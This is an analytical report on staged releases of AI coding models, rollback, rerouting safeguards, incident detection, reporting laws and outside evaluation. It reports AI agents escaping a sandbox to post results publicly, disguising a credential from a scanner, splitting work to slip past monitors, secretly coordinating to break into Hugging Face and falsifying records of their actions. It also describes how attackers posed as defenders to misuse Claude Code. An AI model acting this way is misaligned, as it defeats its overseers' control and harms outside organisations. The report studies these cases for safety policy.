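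A customer can change the model's name in a minute but needs much longer to check the result, because it may have written its instructions for the old model, tested its product with that model and based its prices on what that model cost to run. It may also have promised its own customers a certain quality of work. A careful company can prepare for this. For example, when GPT-5.3-Codex was returning errors in July 2026, GitHub (2026) automatically rerouted its users' requests, though it warned that some might still fail.

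A developer will be more reluctant to withdraw a model when doing so would hurt more customers. This is the best rollback argument for releasing a model first in the developer's own product. While the API is closed, the developer can withdraw the model on weak evidence of a problem without breaking other companies' software, much as OpenAI could pause its long-running internal model.

The advantage shrinks if the product is popular, because its users also come to rely on particular models, and some run Codex from scripts. After OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex from ChatGPT subscriptions, people complained in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. One had tried using GPT-5.5 through the API instead and spent about $10 in two hours.

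### Rolling back some requests or some users

Rerouting is a partial rollback that works in both the API and the product. It can start as soon as a monitor flags something, even if nobody has decided that the whole release has failed.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to judge whether it was dangerous. It sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. Vaughan reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's traffic until the user went through its vetted-access programme or the restriction ended.

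Users didn't always know when they had been rerouted to an older model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the Hacker News forum, a Codex subscriber described noticing on 12 February 2026 that the agent had become slower, turning on its logs and finding GPT-5.2 answering. A message quoted in the developer forum's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* thread shows that OpenAI was still planning to add notices to its Codex products. Silent rerouting also makes the evidence from a first-party stage unreliable, because users who think they are judging the new model may be judging the old one.

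The monitor made many mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for a set of deliberately difficult examples:

| What the monitor checked | Share of dangerous cases it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three out of four flagged responses were therefore false alarms. The share could be lower or higher in ordinary traffic, which has easier cases but also much less misuse. Vaughan lists complaints from people who were reworking a user interface, preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, or improving a video downloader that used their own browser cookies.

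It is also unclear how much safety OpenAI gained from switching to GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the attack scenarios and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed 47%. But the older model did at least as well in three sets of challenges run by the security company Irregular. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 80% against 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both scored 53% on evading defences. Irregular used different harnesses for the two models, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 was still a sensible fallback because it followed OpenAI's cyber rules slightly more often. A developer that relies on rerouting should test the fallback model on the dangerous tasks as carefully as the new one.

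Fable 5 returned with a similar weakness. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Rerouting therefore achieves very little against that method, though it matters for attacks that only Fable 5 could carry out.

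The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate, but it says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

Account limits are another partial rollback. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company can withdraw a customer's access to its most cyber-capable models for seven days when suspicious cyber activity on the API passes a threshold. Customers who need access back sooner have to contact support. OpenAI limits a single end user only after warnings and human review, but a company that doesn't identify its users can lose a week of access because of a false alarm.

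### What stays done

None of these measures undoes what an agent has already done. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data. Codex's "thread/rollback" function removes recent turns from the conversation but doesn't restore deleted files.

A good harness can let users undo more of the damage an agent causes. In the Codex app, users can have the agent work in a separate copy of their project (a worktree) and decide later whether to keep its changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex also saves a snapshot before it deletes a copy it manages. Working in a separate copy protects the original project files, but it can't unsend an email or restore a customer database that the agent changed over the network. API customers' harnesses won't gain similar protection just because the developer delays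 the API release, which is a reason to require it.

Rolling back a model can't undo some of the harm that has spread beyond the developer's systems. When OpenAI brought back the old model, that didn't undo the quarrels people had with their families on GPT-4o's advice. Anyone who got working attack code from Fable 5 before 12 June still had it after the suspension. Anthropic's 30-day data retention could help it identify who had used a bypass and warn the owners of vulnerable software, which is the most a developer can do at that point.

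### A rollback drill

A developer can practise nearly all of this with staff and test accounts before the launch. The times below are illustrative.

1. Add a harmless fault to the product, such as an instruction that makes the agent skip a test, without telling the engineers on duty. Time how long they take to notice it and to work out whether the model, the harness or the instructions are to blame.
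2. Reverse the model, harness, instructions and safeguards one at a time, to make sure that each works with the current versions of the others. Changing the instructions should take less than an hour.
3. On a Friday evening, switch the model off for test accounts in the product, the API and every reseller's cloud. Allow four hours, slightly more than Anthropic needed for Fable 5.
4. Repeat this while agents are halfway through long jobs. They should stop in a state that a person can repair, and a weaker model shouldn't take over a job it can't finish safely.
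5. Send the fallback model as many requests as it would get at the busiest hour. Opus 4.8 had 12 minutes of errors soon after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). That may have been a coincidence, since it had also had errors earlier that week, but a rush of users could do the same.
6. Flag some harmless accounts on purpose. Check that their users get a clear notice, and time how long support takes to restore their access.
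7. Use the logs to list every session that ran the faulty version, and write to the test users with instructions for finding and repairing the damage.

The developer should repeat the drill whenever it adds a reseller or changes the fallback model. If a reseller can't remove the model within four hours, the developer should keep new models off that reseller's cloud until the reseller can.

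## Checking which incidents were caught, by whom and how soon

A developer can't roll back a fault until someone notices it. Only one of the six incidents below was discovered during a first-party stage, and in that case a user worked out what was wrong.

| Incident | Where the model was running | Who noticed | How long it took | Harm by then | Did control of the harness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
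| A long-running OpenAI model got around its limits (2026) | Staff use and internal tests | OpenAI | Not published | The model had posted results on a public site | Yes, but OpenAI has that control over any staff use |
| OpenAI's coding agents worked around restrictions (2025–26) | Staff use | A monitor and employees | The monitor took up to 30 minutes after a session | OpenAI reported nothing serious | It made full records easier to get |
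| OpenAI's safeguards sent harmless requests to an older model (February 2026) | Codex, before GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API | A subscriber | About a week after launch | Slower and weaker answers | A little, because Codex kept a log the user could read |
| A criminal extorted organisations (2025) | Claude Code | Anthropic | Start date not published | Up to a month of attacks, potentially on 17 or more organisations | Anthropic gives no sign of it |
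| A state-backed group spied on organisations (2025) | Claude Code, inside the group's own software | Anthropic | Start date not published | About 30 targets, a handful of them breached | Anthropic gives no sign of it |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | An OpenAI test environment | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI traced it 9 days after the breach began | Agents had taken credentials, private data and code | Probably, for prevention |

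To judge how quickly a developer reacted, an outsider needs to know when the incident began, when the first sign of it appeared, when someone understood what was happening and when it stopped. Developers seldom publish all four dates. Of these cases, only the Hugging Face break-in has all four on public record.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The best argument for widening access gradually comes from the long-running OpenAI model that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI has given examples of failures that appeared when staff used it.

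Some incidents happened because the model was persistent. In one internal test, it was working on a public contest to train small language models. It had been told to share its results only inside the company, but the contest's rules called for a public entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out and then posted the entry.

In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that an automated scanner wouldn't detect it, and told the user it was doing so. Each step looked acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

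OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models tended to forget instructions during long jobs, so it trained the model to remember them. It built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the agent had done. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

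The argument for staging is that tests written in advance mostly cover failures people have already thought of. An agent that works for days gets into situations nobody planned for, mainly when people give it real work. Somebody therefore has to use the model before the developer can find these failures, and it is better if that group is small, the developer watches it closely and nobody depends on the model yet. Each failure then becomes a test for later models, and a safeguard built for the small group can protect everyone else afterwards. OpenAI also extended a safeguard in this way, developing the monitoring it added to GPT-6 Astra in Codex and the API from its internal system.

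That is a good argument for letting staff use a model first, but the resulting safeguard reached the API without a period in which only Codex users had the model.

OpenAI doesn't say how many failures there were or how long it took to notice them. Its standard for low severity is also loose. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every program the agent had permission to stop on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

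Even this small stage had effects that OpenAI couldn't reverse. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

### The monitor on OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI was already monitoring its employees' coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and passes suspicious cases to people.

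In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of which OpenAI's testers set off on purpose. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, plus others that might have gone unnoticed.

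About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read them all. If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, OpenAI's staff ran more than 65,000 sessions a day. At that rate, they would produce the 600,000 sessions needed in the earlier example, for an event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, in about nine days. But those sessions cover every model the staff used, and a new model open to only a few of them would take much longer to reach 600,000.

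The monitor's agreement with staff reports is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number of reports. If employees had independently reported 10 cases and the monitor had flagged all 10, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 74% of similar cases. If it had flagged all of 60 reported cases, OpenAI could be equally confident that it catches at least 95%. Employees also report only the cases they notice, which are probably the easier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways.

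Critics have also objected to using a model to monitor copies of itself. If GPT-5.4 were scheming, the copy monitoring it might not report it, and OpenAI would see no sign of a problem. OpenAI staff have replied that they check each session several times with different monitors, including older models. They also say that the misbehaviour they mainly see is an obsession with completing the task.

This is a decent answer for now, because another copy of the model has little reason to protect an agent that is merely too eager to finish a job. But the monitors could all miss the same misbehaviour without colluding, because one company trained them in similar ways. Adding another developer's model as a monitor would help, and so would planting misbehaviour that OpenAI's own models find hard to recognise.

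Through the monitor, OpenAI had already seen behaviour like the long-running model's. When one coding agent lacked a permission it needed, it tried to hide suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them. Months later, the long-running model disguised a credential in much the same way, and OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch it. Finding a fault while staff use a model is only useful if the developer also adds it to the tests for the next model.

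### Extortion and espionage through Claude Code

Employees are unlikely to use a coding agent for crime, so developers have to look at public use to learn how well they detect misuse. Anthropic has published two detailed cases of misuse from Claude Code. The attackers were using Anthropic's own harness, so the company had the visibility that a first-party stage offers, although it wasn't keeping a model out of the API at the time.

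Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. In response, Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity.

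Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more ambitious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers told it they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and split each attack into tasks that seemed legitimate in isolation. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

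In both cases Anthropic acted after the attackers had reached some of their victims. Anthropic didn't publish when either operation started, so the delay can't be calculated. It does say that the attackers' cover story kept the espionage campaign undetected long enough to get under way.

Control of the harness doesn't appear to have helped much. Anthropic says it eventually detected the espionage because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, a pattern Anthropic could have seen in API traffic too. Anthropic's simulated extract from one of the extortionist's sessions indicates that he or she had turned off confirmations, so user approvals were of little use. The spies ran many copies of Claude Code from their own software, much as they could have used an API.

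This evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some detection methods secret, and account logins may have helped it link the attackers' activity. To show that its own product made a difference, Anthropic would have to publish the time from first misuse to first ban for a set of Claude Code cases and a similar set from the API.

Outsiders can also be an important source of warnings. The August report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting, then more through information other organisations shared privately. A developer can get warnings like these whichever way it releases its models.

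### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

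OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Customers also ask for things that can't be done, so developers should include impossible tasks when they test how agents behave.

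OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that somebody has taken over an internal software server, and begin to rebuild it |
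| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | OpenAI opens its API to GPT-5.6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

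One of OpenAI's teams saw the first signs 55 days before the company understood what had happened. OpenAI had alerts, but the people in charge of incident response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. The company made the connection on 20 July, the same day it published its reassuring account of the long-running model.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company but didn't examine how it had detected or handled the incident. They used AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

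Hugging Face did better with less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI-assisted monitoring exposed the intrusion by connecting several weak signals. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models through APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff had to use an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines. OpenAI later admitted the company to its vetted-access programme for security work, but organisations need such access before an attack.

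The break-in happened inside OpenAI, so changing the order of public release could not have prevented it. The timing is still worrying for anyone who relies on staged release. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available through the API the day after agents regained internet access, and agents running a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer safeguards later took part in the attack. A developer should have to resolve serious alerts about a model, including those from research and testing, before giving more people access to it.

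OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did not help here. It covered more than 99.9% of staff coding sessions, but OpenAI had put much less effort into monitoring research runs. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what it had missed when it developed that monitoring.

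After the incident, OpenAI tested the models with Codex's normal harness and system instructions. In these preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Auto-review, the model that checks risky steps in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI examined.

This hundredfold reduction is the strongest evidence in the six cases that the developer's own harness can prevent harm. It also makes experience in Codex a poor guide to how the model will behave through the API. Suppose OpenAI had watched enough Codex sessions to be confident that a certain kind of attack happened in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of them. If another company's harness lacked whatever caused the reduction, the rate there could be as high as 1 in 1,000. OpenAI made its comparison on one unusual hacking test, so the real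 difference may be much smaller. A developer that finds such a large effect should test the model in several outside harnesses before it opens the API, or require API customers to use protections similar to those in its own harness.

### What a stage limited to staff can do

Much of what OpenAI did with the long-running model would be difficult in a public product. OpenAI could monitor nearly every session, without making exceptions for customers with zero data retention. It could also keep the group of users small and pause the model for everyone without interrupting any outside company's work.

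A staff stage also lets the developer stop first and investigate afterwards. Since the break-in, OpenAI has expected its teams to pause research activity if they receive an urgent alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A rule like that might have stopped the test on 27 June. The rule is easy to follow with a handful of alerts a day, but in a public product with thousands of false alarms it would constantly interrupt people who had done nothing wrong.

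Staff use carries its own danger because employees' agents can sometimes read or change the company's internal code, including its safeguards. On 19 July, agents running on another research model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research computing. A developer needs strong containment before giving a new model even to its own staff.

Paying customers can reveal problems that staff can't, because some customers are criminals, and many work on systems the developer doesn't know or use the product in ways it didn't expect. Anthropic's employees had used Claude Code without catching the bug that discarded its reasoning. But a public release may reveal an attack only after it has harmed someone, so simulated attacks and trials with vetted testers should come first.

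The GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests that a public first-party stage is better used to find safeguards that are too strict. Codex users discovered that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were sending harmless requests to an older model, and at least one noticed 12 days before the API opened. Such mistakes are rarely dangerous, common enough to show up quickly, and annoying enough to give users reason to complain. If OpenAI used those complaints to correct the safeguard before it reached API customers, that would be good evidence that the stage helps, but OpenAI announced no such correction when it opened the API.

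### What developers must report

A developer might find a serious fault during a first-party stage and fix it without telling anyone. Incident-reporting laws limit this, but they cover few of the faults such a stage is likely to reveal.

| Rules | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
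| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
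- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

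Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. It could cover a fault found during a first-party stage or in use by staff, but only if the developer decided that the deception had made a catastrophe materially more likely. The long-running model's behavior might not qualify, because the model hid the credential from a scanner but told the user what it was doing.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report either, according to Mission Local. Arguably, it did. METR found that agents had worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. ExploitGym is a test of hacking, not deception, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. For the break-in to qualify,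 though, the state would also have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that it had endangered the public (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). An incident can therefore lead to a lawsuit even if the state's reporting law doesn't cover it.

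New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing, contrasts the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. The difference in when the first report arrives could be even greater, because New York also requires developers to report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). If such a rule had covered OpenAI's discovery on 5 July, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would have applied only if taking over an internal server counted as an incident, which is doubtful if New York's definition resembles California's.

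The EU Code's reporting deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The Code covers more of the incidents in this section because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even ones far less harmful than a catastrophe. A company that had signed the Code and learned on 20 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face would probably have had to report by 25 July.

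The rules would probably treat faults found during a first-party stage like this:

| What the developer finds | SB 53 report? | EU Code report? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a user's project | No | Only if the harm is serious |
| Researchers get past a safeguard, as Amazon's did with Fable 5, and nobody comes to harm | No | No |
| A criminal uses the agent to extort 17 organisations | Only if the harm is on a catastrophic scale | Yes |
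| The model deceives the developer's monitor during ordinary use | Only if catastrophe becomes materially more likely | Only if serious harm follows |

Opening the API doesn't change these answers. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, so a release in Codex or Claude Code counts. By then the developer must have published a transparency report, which has to summarize its risk assessments if the developer is a large company. The law requires another report for a substantially modified model, but not when the same model moves from the product to the API. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which gives officials some information about the stage when only staff use the model.

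Outsiders will learn little from these filings, because California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and, from January 2027, will publish only an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. A developer that wants credit for a first-party stage should therefore publish its own list of incidents before it opens the API. The list should give each incident's start and end dates, the first warning, who recognised the problem and when, and whether any of the evidence came from the harness.

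## Measuring what outside evaluators lose

Outsiders who can test a model themselves don't have to rely on the developer's own list of incidents. During a first-party stage, most can test it only inside the developer's product, which may lack several things a careful test needs. In the table below, sampling settings are the controls that affect how a model produces its answers, such as how long it reasons before answering.

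| What an evaluator needs | What can go wrong in the product | Which results suffer | Does the public API supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the system instructions and harness | The developer writes both and may change them mid-test | Comparisons between developers, and predictions about other harnesses | Yes |
| A fixed model version | An update arrives halfway through | Repeat tests and comparisons over time | Usually, through dated versions |
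| Sampling settings | The product offers fewer choices | Estimates of the most the model can do | Mostly |
| Thousands of runs | Usage limits stop the test | Small differences and rare failures | Yes, at a price |
| Full logs | The product may show only a summary of the reasoning | Checks for cheating and deliberate underperformance | Tool calls, but not OpenAI's raw reasoning |
| Notice of rerouting | An older model answers some items | Scores for dangerous skills | Not always |
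| Permission | The terms may forbid automated tests or attacks on safeguards | Published tests of safeguards | Not always |

An API delay mainly deprives evaluators of the first four items, because the public API often doesn't provide the other three either. Codex is also easier to test than most products, since people can script it, change its published code or, as Willison did, bypass the harness.

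Usage limits are harder to get around. Suppose one model solves 80% of tasks and another solves 82%. An evaluator needs about 6,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Few subscriptions would allow that many long agent tasks.

### How much the harness changes a score

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses for it. The standard one is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer built. Astra's adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

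ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model got that score with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Other models show similar gaps.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably with an adapter) |
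| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness changes which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness but loses by about 2 points in the other column.

The sampling settings can matter as much. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so chance may explain some of the variation, but the model scored at least 35 points higher with the adapter at every setting.

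OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness was misleading. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history got too long. When OpenAI turned on the two features it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommended that evaluators do the same. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out such developer-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

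ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, which is the sensible solution. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, but a safety evaluator should pay more attention to the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever works best. Readers still have to check which score they are seeing. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complained that the company had declared the "AGI era" based on that score.

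These gaps measure how wrong an evaluator could be if it had to accept someone else's harness. OpenAI offers the same two features to API customers, so the gaps don't measure what Codex adds to a model.

A developer's own harness can also lower a score. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness and under an hour in Codex, OpenAI's harness, although it couldn't run exactly the same tasks in both and warned that the comparison was imperfect. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working.

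In a later test, METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found neither product significantly better or worse. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although no user was present. Coding agents work with people who check in and correct them, so an evaluator that runs one unattended may underestimate the model, which is more dangerous for safety than overestimating it.

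### What hidden rerouting does to a score

An evaluator usually knows which harness it is using, but it may not know which model answered. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which the new model would solve 80%. The developer secretly sends 50 of them (5%) to an older model. The new model would have solved 40 of those 50, and the older one solves 25. The score therefore falls from 80% to 78.5%. In general,

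bias = share of items rerouted × (new model's success rate on them − older model's success rate on them)

Here that is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, enough to put the model behind a competitor that scored 79%. Ten full runs would reduce the margin of error to at most about 0.8 points either way, but this would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong score, because repeating the test doesn't correct the 1.5-point error.

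Scores are distorted much more if the rerouting concentrates on one subject, as it does when a developer looks for hacking. If 100 of the 1,000 items are about hacking and all 50 rerouted items are among them, the hacking score falls from 80% to 65%. That score understates how dangerous the model is when someone gets past the safeguard.

Agents add another problem because a single task takes many requests. If the developer reroutes 5% of requests at random and each task takes 20, the older model will handle at least one request in 64% of the tasks. Real rerouting would be less random, but rerouting 5% of requests can still affect far more than 5% of the tasks in a test.

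If the developer marked the rerouted items, the evaluator could at least put bounds on the error. In the first example, the new model solved 760 of the 950 items it answered. On the whole test, it would have scored between 76%, if it had failed all the rerouted items, and 81%, if it had solved them all.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that Codex won't silently switch models "through this control", meaning the button that offers the user a faster model. This doesn't rule out silent rerouting by other means. A developer that wants outsiders to trust their scores should record in the logs which model produced each answer.

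### Fable 5's hidden limits

Naming the model wouldn't have been enough with Claude Fable 5, because at its launch in June 2026 Anthropic had the model itself give weaker answers to some requests without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the limits applied to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic told users when Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards redirected them to a weaker model, but it disclosed the limits on AI development only in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

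Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing them this way would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. The argument has some merit, since a determined user who sees an open refusal knows to rephrase the request.

Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his research in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using the full model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

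Howard's objection matters for measurement as well as for fairness. Several evaluators try to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR has a set of tests for this. If the limits applied to those tests, outsiders would measure the weakened model and underestimate how quickly Anthropic could progress with the full one. The 0.03% figure doesn't rule this out, because a test of AI research could consist almost entirely of requests that trigger the limits.

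Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the classifiers.

Fable 5 was available through the API from its first day, so API access alone doesn't guarantee a fair test. A developer with good reason to hide a safeguard from ordinary users could still tell vetted evaluators, after each test, which answers the safeguard had weakened.

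### Codex models that outsiders tested late

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex in November 2025, and VentureBeat reported then that the model wasn't yet available through a public API. OpenAI made it available through the API about two weeks later, on 4 December. *GPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025), by the model-testing company Vals AI, gives that day as the date of both the model's release and Vals AI's first results.

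METR didn't have to wait to test the model, which it accessed through OpenAI's Responses API. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the evaluation to 19 November. But METR lacked a setting it wanted for requesting several answers at once. Its harness therefore used more tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per action, and METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task.

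GPT-5.3-Codex reached the public in February 2026 with less outside evidence. The blogger thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI had published far fewer benchmark results than Anthropic had for Opus 4.6, released the same day. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) attributed the claim that the model outperformed its predecessors to OpenAI's own testing. Independent evaluators had to wait about three weeks for ordinary API access, even though OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity.

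A delay of two or three weeks hardly matters to someone choosing a coding model. It matters more if the developer is supposed to use the first-party stage to decide whether to open the API, because evaluators who get access only when the API opens can't influence that decision, even if their results are alarming.

### Who gets in early

The developer chooses nearly all the outsiders who see a model before its release, and often has some control over what they publish.

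METR gets unusually good access. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, through the API, and a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual restrictions), along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. METR published its findings on 26 June, 13 days before GPT-5.6 entered the public API.

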